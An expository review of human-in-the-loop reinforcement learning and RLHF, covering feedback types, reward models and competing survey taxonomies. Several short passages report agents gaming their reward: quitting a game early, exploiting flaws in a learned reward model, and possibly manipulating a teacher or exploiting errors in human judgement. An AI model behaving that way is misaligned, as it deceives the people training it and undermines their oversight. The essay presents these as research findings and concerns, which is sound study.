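# Surveys of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and the case for making human feedback interpretable

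## How people train an agent with feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by acting. After each action it receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it learns to behave in ways that earn higher scores. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people take part while the agent learns. They may rate what it does, compare two of its attempts, suggest a better move, demonstrate the task, or step in before something breaks. Much of the early work concerned robots and games. The release of ChatGPT made one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), widely known. A *trainer* is anyone who gives feedback to a learning agent, from the owner of a household robot to a paid annotator of chatbot answers.

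Reinforcement learning uses human feedback mainly because it is hard to write a formula that scores behaviour well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would measure success. An agent given a rough formula will optimise it and may miss the intention behind it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative scores. Human feedback can help because a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define or perform it.

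People disagree about how much the trainer has to understand. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argued that trainers give better feedback when they can see how the agent perceives its world and how their guidance affects the agent. To judge that claim, readers need some idea of what a trainer's signal is and where it enters the agent's learning.

### A robot, a room and a door

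In a simple reinforcement learning task, a robot moves across a floor of square tiles to go through a door at one side. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the tile it stands on. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring tile. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, which is a number, such as 1 for the move that takes the robot through the door and 0 for every other move. Researchers formalise such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, the starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the route that led there.

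The *return* of a route is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward for the first move counts in full, the reward for the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the door, a robot three moves away that goes straight there earns a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A route of five moves earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The shorter route has a higher return only because of the discount.

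A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify one action or assign a probability to each. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. If a robot's policy is to walk straight to the door, the tile three moves away has a value of 0.81. Actions have values too. If the robot steps back from that tile and then heads for the door, it needs five moves in all, so stepping back has a value of 0.66. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state under the policy, which for stepping back is about −0.15.

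Some learning algorithms estimate these values and choose the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly, and some do both. With any of them, an untrained robot can wander this room for a long time before it receives any sign of what the task is, because the reward is 0 everywhere except at the door.

### What a trainer can tell the agent

The simplest help a trainer can give is *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of behaviour as good or bad, often expressed as +1 or −1. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) lists systems that accept it through buttons, speech, gestures or recordings of brain activity. This feedback takes little effort to give but conveys little information. A robot that receives −1 for stepping left still has to find out which other direction it should have taken.

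A *preference* is a choice between two pieces of behaviour. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, partly because they can judge the two pieces against each other, whereas a lone rating requires the trainer to keep a steady standard in mind. The drawback is again that one answer conveys little, and the two pieces also have to be comparable.

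In *action advice*, the trainer names an action. Najar and Chetouani distinguish instructions, given before the robot acts, from corrective feedback, which tells the robot afterwards what it should have done. Both save the robot some trial and error, but an engineer must first link each word or gesture to an action. In a *demonstration*, the trainer does the task, for example by steering the robot to the door with a joystick. This gives the robot a complete route, but it requires the trainer's continuous attention and skill that the trainer may not have. People also often demonstrate behaviour that differs from what they would want from a machine, which Kaufmann and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on demonstrations alone.

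*Interventions* block an agent's action before it takes effect. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid like the room above but with lava pits, where the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −200 for falling into a pit. A human checks every move. If the move leads into lava, the human blocks it, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no sign that a person was involved. The human doesn't need to know the task perfectly. Suppose their estimates of each action's value are off by at most β, and they block every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the best estimate. Abel and colleagues proved that the human then never blocks the best action, and that any action they allow is worth at most 4β less than the best one.

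Two features of that work recur across the field. First, the proof and the framework assume a human who knows roughly how the agent will use their responses, but in practice people may not know this. Second, because a live overseer is slow and tires, a program written by someone who knew the task replaced the human. Such a *simulated trainer* usually answers from a known reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the delays and unreliability of real people may explain why so many studies use one. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but a program that answers from the true reward has nothing to misunderstand, so it cannot show how misunderstanding affects training.

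### Where the signal enters learning

When a trainer presses +1 as a robot steps towards a door, the press can act on the reward, the value function or the policy. The trainer sees only a button, so they can't tell which of these it affects.

If the press enters the *reward*, the algorithm adds it to the environment's reward. One common formula is R′ = R + βĤ, where R is the ordinary reward, Ĥ is a model of the feedback this trainer tends to give, and β is now a weight that shrinks as learning goes on. The press then behaves like any other reward, so moves before the one that earned it also get credit. With γ at 0.9, the previous move gets 0.9 of the credit and the one before that gets 0.81. A robot might therefore collect more reward by staying on a tile where it is often praised.

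If the press enters the *value function*, it counts as immediate information about how good that action is in that state, and an algorithm can add βĤ to its own estimate of the action's value. If it enters the *policy*, it changes how likely the robot is to choose the action. One method of this kind works out from the feedback which policy the trainer seems to have in mind, and multiplies that policy's probabilities by the robot's own. If the robot would step forward 40% of the time and left 60% of the time, and the trainer's presses imply 90% and 10%, the products are 0.36 and 0.06. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give the robot about an 86% chance of stepping forward. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that shaping the policy needs no well-formulated reward function but does assume a trainer who knows a nearly optimal way to do the task.

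Najar and Chetouani add a fourth entry point, the decision itself. The trainer overrides a single choice without changing anything the robot has stored, and the robot is left to learn from what follows. These entry points can overlap, as with the lava overseer, who both blocks the action and alters the reward.

### The RLHF loop

In the methods so far, the trainer can supplement an existing reward. RLHF usually has no such reward, so it fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward a trainer's feedback implies, and trains a policy to score well on it. This saves labour, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score by hand. Christiano and colleagues' version works as follows.

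1. The current policy acts, and the system records what happens.
2. The system picks two short clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long.
3. A trainer picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or declares the two impossible to compare. A tie counts half for each clip, and the system discards a pair that the trainer could not compare.
4. The reward model, a neural network that assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip, adjusts to fit all the answers so far.
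5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour to compare.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the same cycle into four phases, and other accounts use two or three. In the 2017 system the parts ran at the same time, so the agent did not wait for the trainer. The trainers were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They spent three to five seconds on an average pair of clips and between half an hour and five hours on a whole task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did. To choose the pairs, the system trained several reward models and selected clips on which their predictions differed most. Its designers called this shortcut crude, and it made results worse on some tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned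 to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

For a chatbot, people compare answers instead of clips. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model generate answers and optimise it against the reward model's scores. He now treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product, alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A model can also replace the human judge, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a model that processes both images and text does the labelling for a simulated robotic arm.

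### From choices to rewards

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards, which are numbers, to answers, which are choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Add up the predicted rewards r̂ over each clip. The probability that the trainer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum \hat r_2\right)}$$

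Say the rewards in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second to 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the model predicts that the trainer will choose the first clip with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the rewards, the system compares each prediction with the trainer's actual answer and applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had given that answer. If the trainer picks the first clip, the penalty is 0.31. If the trainer picks the second, the penalty is 1.31, and the reward model changes more sharply, lowering its estimate for the first clip and raising it for the second. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Preferences therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues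 rescaled it to average zero. They also left out discounting within the clip, which treats the trainer as indifferent to when in those two seconds the good part came. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, they assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits any prediction to 95%.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses the formula in this form. The formula models the trainer as someone who chooses between clips according to the total reward in each, with some noise.

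### Interpretability and explanation

Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. They call a system interpretable if its user can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Explainability covers methods that show what influenced a decision. A robot that follows a short list of rules, such as "if the door is ahead and the tile is free, step forward", is interpretable on its own. A robot that uses a large neural network to steer from camera images is not, but an engineer can still produce a *saliency map*, a picture that marks which parts of the camera image most influenced the output. If the map highlights the door frame, it partly explains the robot's output at that moment, but it doesn't show why the robot turned left instead of right.

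Many authors use "interpretability" and "explanation" interchangeably, as Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge. Looser definitions fit most of the literature. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system works or why it behaves as it does, and an explanation is information produced for a person about why a system took an action, asked a question or gave a score. Interpretability in this sense depends on the person, so a robot may be clear enough to the engineer who built it but not to the forester who has to train it.

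### What a trainer may fail to understand

People's feedback also depends on what they are looking at. A trainer can fail to understand an agent in at least three different ways, and an explanation that fixes one may not help with the others.

A trainer may misread the behaviour they are judging. For example, a robot may stop in the middle of a room because its sensors detected a cable on the floor, or because its policy has no useful action for that position. The trainer should give +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but a two-second clip looks the same in both. A saliency map, a longer clip or a view through the robot's camera might help the trainer distinguish them.

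A trainer can also see the behaviour clearly but misunderstand how the learner uses the feedback. Two well-known systems for learning from evaluative feedback, TAMER and COACH, differ on this point. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe them, TAMER treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is under the best possible policy, while COACH treats it as an advantage, a comparison with the agent's current policy. A clumsy step that is still better than the robot's usual effort should therefore get a low score in TAMER and positive feedback in COACH. A trainer who has never heard of either system will press whatever feels right. Najar and Chetouani report from experiments that some trainers press to encourage the next action rather than to judge the last one, which violates the assumption that feedback evaluates what the agent has just done. Showing trainers the robot's camera view would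 not correct this, but a sentence of instruction might.

It is unclear how much it matters whether raters understand the algorithm they are training. Christiano and colleagues stressed that the raters in their 2017 experiments did not, yet the agents learned most of the tasks. Choosing the better of two clips may leave less room for error than pressing +1. But the experiments compared these raters only with simulated trainers and the true reward, so they do not show whether raters who understood the algorithm would have done better.

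Finally, a trainer can judge every clip correctly and know the Bradley–Terry formula, yet still not know what reward the system has learned from the answers. If the door is next to a window, the clips in which the robot gets close to the door are also the bright ones, so a reward model that rewards brightness will fit the answers as well as one that rewards progress. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons are prone to this kind of confusion because each answer contains so little information. Someone could catch the error by inspecting what the reward model rewards. A trainer who is still comparing clips could also notice the robot parking by the window and mark that behaviour down, without ever seeing the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped agents from exploiting flaws in the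 learned reward. This works only while someone is still watching and can see the fault in a clip.

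## What the surveys cover and how they divide the field

Researchers have studied agents that learn from people under several names, so a search for one name will miss much of the work. Kaufmann and colleagues trace *preference-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers its goal from comparisons, to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. RLHF began as another name for the same idea, and Christiano and colleagues wrote about preference-based learning in the 2017 paper that others now cite as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF more broadly, for any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's goal, whether that feedback is comparisons, ratings, corrections or remarks in plain language. Researchers who design interfaces tend to use the term *interactive reinforcement learning*, which also includes help that speeds up learning without defining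 the goal.

The surveys follow these divisions, so they differ in which trainers they consider and in how much those trainers have to know.

### What each survey covers

Wirth and colleagues surveyed preference-based learning in 2017. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, they concentrated on choices between two *trajectories*, or recorded sequences of states and actions, and mostly on methods that learn a policy from those choices without fitting a reward model. Reward models have since become the dominant approach, and Kaufmann and colleagues present their own survey as a continuation of the earlier one. They include work in which the system learns a reward model, human feedback is the only source of information about the goal, people give feedback while the agent is learning, and the agent does not have to wait for them.

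These conditions exclude many situations in which a person works alongside an agent. The overseer in Abel and colleagues' lava grid does not meet two of them, because the grid has its own reward and the overseer must check each move before the agent makes it. The conditions also exclude a person who watches a robot continuously while it learns, although that person has an unusually good chance to see how the robot responds to feedback.

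Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) wrote *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* for interface designers. They selected papers published between 2010 and 2019 in robotics, human–computer interaction and game AI that covered the main directions of research. They sort the work by the part of the learner that feedback changes: the reward function, the policy, the value function or the *exploration process* (how the agent chooses what to try next). Most of the 22 entries in their comparison ran in a game or a simulation. Like Retzlaff and colleagues, they note that shaping the policy assumes a user who knows a nearly optimal way to do the task, and they say the same of guiding exploration. A user can know this without knowing how the agent learns. They also write that nobody yet knows which of the four parts is least affected by poor feedback.

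Najar and Chetouani cover advice, which they define as any teaching signal that a person can give without carrying out the task. This excludes demonstrations. They describe no search procedure, so a reader can't tell which papers they left out.

Casper and colleagues (2023) reviewed the open problems of RLHF, with a focus on security, governance and transparency. Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers to that review for the concerns that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise, and that it may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. In both cases, the teacher approves of something they would reject if they understood it better.

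*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, April 2026) is a narrower survey. This tutorial covers language models, is built around pairwise comparisons and does not attempt a complete review. It illustrates these comparisons with a real example in which a person asked two chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

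The example also shows how little a comparison records, since the person may have liked the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply. In the simplest version that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the reward model assigns a weight to each number in a language model's representation of an answer. For LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, there are 4,096 of these weights, and each comparison provides one binary choice for fitting them. Liu, Shi and Sun treat human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators. A statistician can work with that description, but it doesn't distinguish a trainer who misread the answer from one who has unusual taste.

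*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and presents the largest classification.

| Survey | Scope and choice of papers | How it divides the field | The trainer's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues (2017) | Preference-based learning, mainly choices between two trajectories | Emphasis on learning a policy without a reward model | The person supplies choices |
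| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Robotics, interface research and game AI, 2010–2019; a selection meant to cover the main directions | The part of the learner that feedback changes | Some methods assume a person who knows a nearly optimal way to do the task |
| Najar and Chetouani | Advice without demonstrations; no stated search procedure | How people give advice, how the system interprets it and where it enters learning | People use evaluation to guide future actions; writing rules takes knowledge of the robot |
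| Casper and colleagues (2023) | Open problems of RLHF | Emphasis on security, governance and transparency | Agents may exploit errors in human judgement |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | RLHF, mainly after 2017; four conditions for inclusion | Feedback, collection of answers, reward model, policy | The right interpretation can depend on whether the person means to teach |
| Retzlaff and colleagues (2024) | Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning in general | Human involvement | Trainers need to see how the agent perceives its world and what their guidance does |
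| Metz and colleagues | 141 papers, 2008–2024, from a keyword search | Nine dimensions and seven qualities of feedback | The trainer's knowledge is context that affects feedback; explanations are a separate topic |
| Liu, Shi and Sun | Language models; a tutorial | Methods with and without a separate reward model | Feedback is noisy, subjective and uneven across annotators |

### How a signal becomes a change in the agent

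Najar and Chetouani build on a scheme from the early 1980s for machines that take advice. The machine receives the advice, turns it into an internal representation, converts that into a usable form, integrates it with existing knowledge and evaluates the advice. They merge the last three steps into one, which they call *shaping*. They therefore classify a signal by how a person gives it, how the system interprets it and how it enters learning.

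A person can give *general advice* before learning starts, such as the rule "if the door is ahead, step forward". *Contextual advice* depends on the situation in which the person gives it. For example, where a robot ends up when told to go "left" depends on where it starts. Najar and Chetouani divide contextual advice into *guidance*, which concerns what the agent should do next, and *feedback*, which concerns what it has just done. Guidance may narrow the options to a few actions, or to just one, in which case they call it an instruction. Feedback may be evaluative ("that was wrong") or corrective ("you should have gone left").

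When "left" is an instruction, the system attaches it to the robot's current tile, but when it is a correction, the system has to attach it to the previous tile. A trainer who speaks half a second late can therefore teach the robot something about the wrong tile.

General advice is harder for a trainer to give than contextual advice. To write useful rules in advance, a person has to know the task, foresee the situations that will come up and know what the robot's sensors can detect. A person can say "left" at the right moment without any of this, but the system then has to infer which features of the situation made "left" the right move.

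Interpretation comes next. An engineer usually fixes the meaning of each button, word or gesture beforehand, which requires programming for every new task and stops people from using the signals that come naturally to them. Some systems instead learn the meanings from examples that people have annotated, or by matching instructions to recorded performances of the task. In work by Grizou and colleagues, a robot was given a list of possible tasks but not told which one its trainer had in mind or what the trainer's words meant. It inferred both together by searching for the task and the meanings that best fitted each other and everything the trainer had said.

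A system can also infer what a signal means from what it has already learned about the task. Suppose a trainer makes the same unfamiliar gesture on three tiles, meaning the same thing each time. The robot's policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6 on the first tile, 0.7 on the second and 0.2 on the third, and "forward" has the remaining probability each time. One method picks the action that is more probable on the most tiles, which is "left", with two out of three. Another multiplies the probabilities and picks "forward", because 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 for "forward" is higher than 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 for "left". The trainer cannot see which method the robot uses.

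The interpreted signal can then enter learning through the reward, the value function, the policy or the individual decision. Najar and Chetouani also distinguish systems that use each signal directly from those that build a model of the trainer from many signals and use it later. In *action biasing*, for example, the system adds the model's prediction to each action's value when choosing what to do, but doesn't change its stored values. In *control sharing*, the system has a set probability, such as 30%, of taking the action the model predicts the trainer would approve of, and otherwise follows its own policy.

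Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, compared several such techniques and found that a technique did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the stored values. Najar and Chetouani suggest this is because adding feedback to a stored value mixes two kinds of information. Because of discounting, a stored value also reflects how far away the goal is, while a press of +1 concerns only the last step. They conclude that shaping the policy works best overall, but researchers have studied these effects mainly with evaluative feedback, and the ranking may not hold for instructions.

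Najar and Chetouani also rank the kinds of signal by how much control each gives the trainer, from least to most: evaluation, corrections, instructions and demonstrations. Signals that give more control also require more work from the trainer.

Their discussion includes a result about trainers who press +1 to encourage the next action. People tend to do this when they can only give evaluations, and the agent learns less well as a result. Thomaz and Breazeal improved performance significantly by giving people a separate channel for guidance, without teaching them how the algorithm worked. An interface that fits what people already do may sometimes achieve what an explanation would.

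### Nine dimensions and seven qualities

To build their scheme, Metz and colleagues began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on feedback in reinforcement learning, and tested candidate dimensions against them. Four contributors held the discussions, and six experts joined for one open session. A keyword search then brought the total to 141 papers, and the team expanded the scheme from six dimensions to nine. They required the scheme to classify every paper and separate clearly different approaches, and they required each dimension to relate to some part of the communication between person and agent.

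Their formal description starts with a *measurement*, m, which is whatever the interface records, such as a click, a sentence or a grimace. A translation rule φ turns it into a target and a value:

$$\phi : m \rightarrow (\mathcal{T}, r_{fb})$$

Here 𝒯 is the behaviour that the feedback concerns and r_fb is the number the system assigns to it. A click on a thumbs-up button is trivial to translate, since 𝒯 is the answer on the screen and r_fb is 1. For the sentence "well, that's one way to do it", the system needs another model to guess both 𝒯 and r_fb.

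The nine dimensions describe what goes into this step. The last column of the table applies them to one example, a chatbot user clicking an optional thumbs-up under an answer.

| Dimension | Possible values | An optional thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or no intention | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, or reactive to a request | Proactive |
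| Target relation | Absolute, or relative to another piece of behaviour | Absolute |
| Content level | A particular instance, a feature, or information about the context | Instance |
| Target actuality | Observed or hypothetical behaviour | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | A single step, a segment, an episode or behaviour as a whole | An episode, if the answer completes the task; a segment, if it is part of a longer one |
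| Choice set size | Binary, discrete or infinite | Binary |
| Exclusivity | The only source of feedback, or one of several | Depends on what else the developer uses |

Small changes to the screen can change some entries. The same click becomes reactive if it is a response to a box with the question "was this helpful?" Metz and colleagues point out that this matters because optional feedback tends to come from people with strong views. Suppose someone reads 100 answers, likes 80 of them, and clicks on four they liked and four they disliked. Based on the clicks alone, their approval rate would be 50% instead of 80%. Requesting ratings at random avoids this distortion but interrupts people more.

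The team also lists seven qualities that make feedback good. *Expressiveness* is how well people can convey what they mean, and *ease* is how little time and effort this takes. Researchers can measure both by asking people and timing them. *Definiteness* is how little uncertainty there is about the recorded feedback, including the person's own uncertainty. *Context independence* is how little the feedback depends on circumstances, such as the answers the person saw just before. *Precision* is how consistently people respond to the same thing. *Unbiasedness* is freedom from systematic error, and *informativeness* is how much a response helps improve the reward model.

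A thumbs-up is easy to give but does poorly on most of the other criteria in this list. It can't express a reservation or record that the user hesitated. The screen shows no standard of comparison, so the rating depends on the quality of answer the user has come to expect. Metz and colleagues report that people who give ratings tend to give more positive ones than negative ones, and that people favour language-model answers that are longer or seem more expert. Researchers can estimate such biases if they have a reference set with known correct ratings, but no such set exists for many of the questions people ask a chatbot. A user may also approve of a whole answer because of one good paragraph, and the system then credits the rest equally.

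How the dimensions affect the qualities is still uncertain. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent kind of feedback, and instructions and descriptions to feel more expressive to people. They call for experiments with people of varied backgrounds to test these hypotheses. The dimensions also overlap, so a value on one can determine the value on another. For example, feedback that someone gives unintentionally is implicit by definition.

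Under Najar and Chetouani's scheme, the same thumbs-up is contextual advice, because its meaning depends on the answer above it. It is also feedback, because it concerns something the chatbot has already done, and it is evaluative. The designer has fixed its interpretation in advance. The click acts on the reward if the developer fits a reward model to the clicks and trains the chatbot on that model, or on the policy if the developer uses the click directly to make that answer more probable.

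Najar and Chetouani's scheme helps an engineer decide what to do with a signal they already have, while Metz and colleagues' nine dimensions help a designer choose which signals to collect. Both schemes classify a signal partly by what the person intended, which a click doesn't reveal. For example, someone may press thumbs-up to ask for more answers in the same style. Najar and Chetouani would call that guidance, and Metz and colleagues would call it instruction, but the system records an evaluation.

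### Where the authors agree and where their terms clash

The surveys agree most clearly that more informative feedback takes more effort to give. Najar and Chetouani describe a trade-off between control and the load on the teacher, and Metz and colleagues describe one between expressiveness and ease. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people who produce behaviour convey more than people who only watch it, but find the work more taxing. All of them recommend combining several kinds of feedback, or at least see promise in it. Kaufmann and colleagues give an example in which users could either re-rank a robot's proposed movements or improve one slightly. Users generally preferred to re-rank when there were many possible actions and to make improvements when the task was complex.

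This agreement counts for less than it would if the surveys were independent. Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback by six attributes, including intent, granularity and explicitness, and say they adapted these from an earlier version of Metz and colleagues' framework. Metz and colleagues in turn cite Kaufmann and colleagues. Both surveys list intent as a basic property of feedback, but one group partly borrowed the idea from the other.

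The surveys also use the same words differently, and "feedback" is the worst case. Najar and Chetouani complain that some authors use it only for evaluation and others for correction, though only a correction tells the agent what it should have done. Najar and Chetouani themselves reserve the word for responses to past behaviour, while Metz and colleagues apply it to anything a person conveys to the agent, including demonstrations and goals. So a reader who finds that "feedback" improved learning in an experiment still has to check what people could tell the agent.

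"Guidance" has at least three meanings: any human influence on learning, input that steers exploration, or a suggestion of a few actions. "Shaping" once meant adding extra rewards, but Najar and Chetouani extend it to every way of using advice. Kaufmann and colleagues class natural language as explicit feedback because people use it deliberately to give feedback, while Metz and colleagues class it as implicit because a system has to interpret the words before it can use them.

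Some disagreements lead to different training data. Kaufmann and colleagues usually treat a correction as feedback about one piece of behaviour, while Metz and colleagues treat it as a comparison between what the agent did and what it should have done. Suppose a trainer changes a robot's route to go round a rug. One system may store the new route as a demonstration, while another may store only that the new route is better than the old one. If the trainer fixed the rug problem but ignored a clumsy turn later in the route, the first system will learn to copy that turn.

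The surveys also classify the same technique differently. For example, an agent can treat a trainer's signals as immediate information about which action is best and ignore later consequences, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Najar and Chetouani discuss this under the value function, while Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call such an agent "myopic" and list it under exploration. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also say that labelling an action "bad" belongs under exploration, because the system usually stops trying that action, but in their table two systems that accept such criticism appear under the policy. It is therefore risky to conclude from one survey's categories that, say, feedback on the policy works better than feedback on exploration, because another survey may have sorted the same experiments differently.

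### Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning

Metz and colleagues begin by describing two directions of communication between a trainer and an agent. In the first, which they assign to interactive machine learning, people send feedback to the agent. In the second, which they assign to explainable AI, the agent's outputs go back to people in a form they can follow. Metz and colleagues concentrate on the first direction, but they also describe a tension in the second. An accurate description of the agent's behaviour may be too complicated to follow, but simplifying it makes it less accurate.

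Puiutta and Veith surveyed the second direction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and found that methods for explaining agents often neglect the human side. This is a problem for anyone hoping to give trainers an existing explanation method.

The neglect seems to have continued in work on collecting feedback. Metz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that applications of human feedback in reinforcement learning often disregard human factors. Kaufmann and colleagues provide a rough measure of this. Of the about twenty approaches they list for choosing which questions an agent should ask a person, nearly all select questions by how uncertain the system is, and two consider how simple the question is. Both findings concern how agents collect feedback, so they do not show whether explanation methods have improved since 2020. Puiutta and Veith's verdict is therefore best treated as a judgement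 on the methods available when they wrote.

In practice, the two fields also overlap. Metz and colleagues review ways to show people what an agent did, because people need to find behaviour worth commenting on. The usual display is a video, which shows the situations an agent passed through but leaves the viewer to guess which actions it took. Some researchers tint each frame according to the action. Others plot the agent's position over time and colour each point by the action, or draw the agent's plan into a picture of its surroundings. Metz and colleagues' own prototype lets a trainer rate, rank and correct episodes on one screen, shows measures of how training is going, and lets the trainer return to earlier episodes to see what effect their feedback had. Some of this would help a trainer who wanted to know how their feedback had affected the agent, even though the designers left explanation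 to another field.

Their framework can also account for the trainer's understanding. They describe the conditions under which someone gives feedback as a *feedback state* with three parts: the person, including what they know and how tired they are; the interface, including what information the person can see; and the agent. In principle, a system could record that a trainer had seen only a two-second clip and interpret the answer more cautiously.

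A designer can try to help the trainer understand the agent, or can make the system allow for what the trainer does not understand. Metz and colleagues describe two techniques for the second approach. *Skill assessment questions* estimate how much a person knows about a subject, so that the system can give less weight to a layperson's answer on a hard question. *Distinguishability queries* ask people which pairs of clips they find hard to tell apart, so that the system can give those comparisons less weight and ask about clearer pairs. Both techniques can limit the damage from a poor answer, but they cannot supply the better answer that a trainer might have given with more information.

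### What a literature review can establish

A survey can show what researchers have tried and what they have left out. The count of methods for choosing questions is a good example because anyone can check it against the papers. A survey can also connect results that seem unrelated. Najar and Chetouani noticed that a method for combining a trainer's feedback with a reward was mathematically the same as a method for working out what a gesture means, so improvements to one could also improve the other.

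A gap in a survey may reflect the survey's scope rather than a lack of research. Kaufmann and colleagues use two checklists to compare their survey with twenty earlier surveys and similar articles, and only theirs has a full mark in every column. They chose the columns to match their own aims, so the missing marks elsewhere mostly reflect different aims. Similarly, finding little about live trainers in their survey doesn't mean that nobody has studied them, because its inclusion criteria exclude much of that work.

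Surveys in this field also date quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues write that training a policy directly on human feedback, without a reward model, was long rare and had only recently attracted new interest. By April 2026, Liu, Shi and Sun treated it as one of the two main routes. They also cover feedback from other AI models and training on tasks with checkable results, where a person may not judge the final answer. Metz and colleagues suggest that on such tasks people might contribute more by commenting on the intermediate steps. If so, annotators will need to follow how a system reached its answer, which is harder than choosing between two finished replies.

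A survey cannot show that understanding the agent causes better feedback, because the experiments it collects used different tasks, interfaces, algorithms and people. If agents learned faster in the studies where trainers saw more, the reason might be the extra information, an easier task or a more patient group of volunteers. To separate these, researchers would have to train the same agent on the same task with two groups of people, explain the agent to only one group, and compare what the agents learn.

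## The argument that human feedback needs explanations

Retzlaff and colleagues base their advice about trainers on the broader claim that reinforcement learning always involves people, even when the finished agent works alone, and that explanation is critical to its success in real-world applications. Their article is part survey of explanation methods and part position paper, so it mixes findings with recommendations.

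They don't number their steps, but a reader can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People shape every reinforcement learning system. Someone chooses the states, the actions and the reward, someone decides whether the agent is ready for use, and often someone trains it.
2. The agent behaves better if these people do their work well.
3. They do it better if they understand the agent.
4. Explanations give them that understanding.
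5. Nothing simpler would serve as well.

The conclusion is that reinforcement learning needs explanations to succeed in the real world. Retzlaff and colleagues state versions of the first four premises and leave the fifth implicit. The fifth is needed to justify the word "critical", because the other four show only that explanations would help.

The first premise uses "human in the loop" in a very wide sense, which includes an engineer who writes a reward function and never touches the system again. An agent that learns a video game from the score, for example, has a designer but no trainer. The first premise is therefore true, but the other premises have to establish that anyone should explain anything to a trainer.

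### Four phases and a forestry robot

Retzlaff and colleagues divide a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment phases, and expect teams to return to an earlier one when they find a fault. They also distinguish three kinds of people. The machine learning specialist builds the system. The domain expert knows the field the agent will work in but not the technology. The end-user works with the finished product and lacks the expertise to judge whether a policy is correct.

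Their running example is a robot that crosses a forest to a given place, identifies tree species, and copes with rough ground and bystanders. They report no trials with it, and note that forestry robots have had few real-world applications because of problems with robustness and security.

During *development*, the specialist defines the task and chooses the algorithm. The specialist must understand how those choices affect learning and how one version of the model differs from the next. A badly specified reward could leave the forestry robot unable to navigate. One proposal is to use models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Another is *policy querying*, in which a developer asks "when do you do X?" and receives a summary of the situations in which the model does it. This could show why the robot stopped and which object it had classified as an obstacle. *Counterfactuals*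 describe how a different situation would have changed the decision. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend quick, shallow explanations throughout development and slow, detailed ones for a few saved versions of the model.

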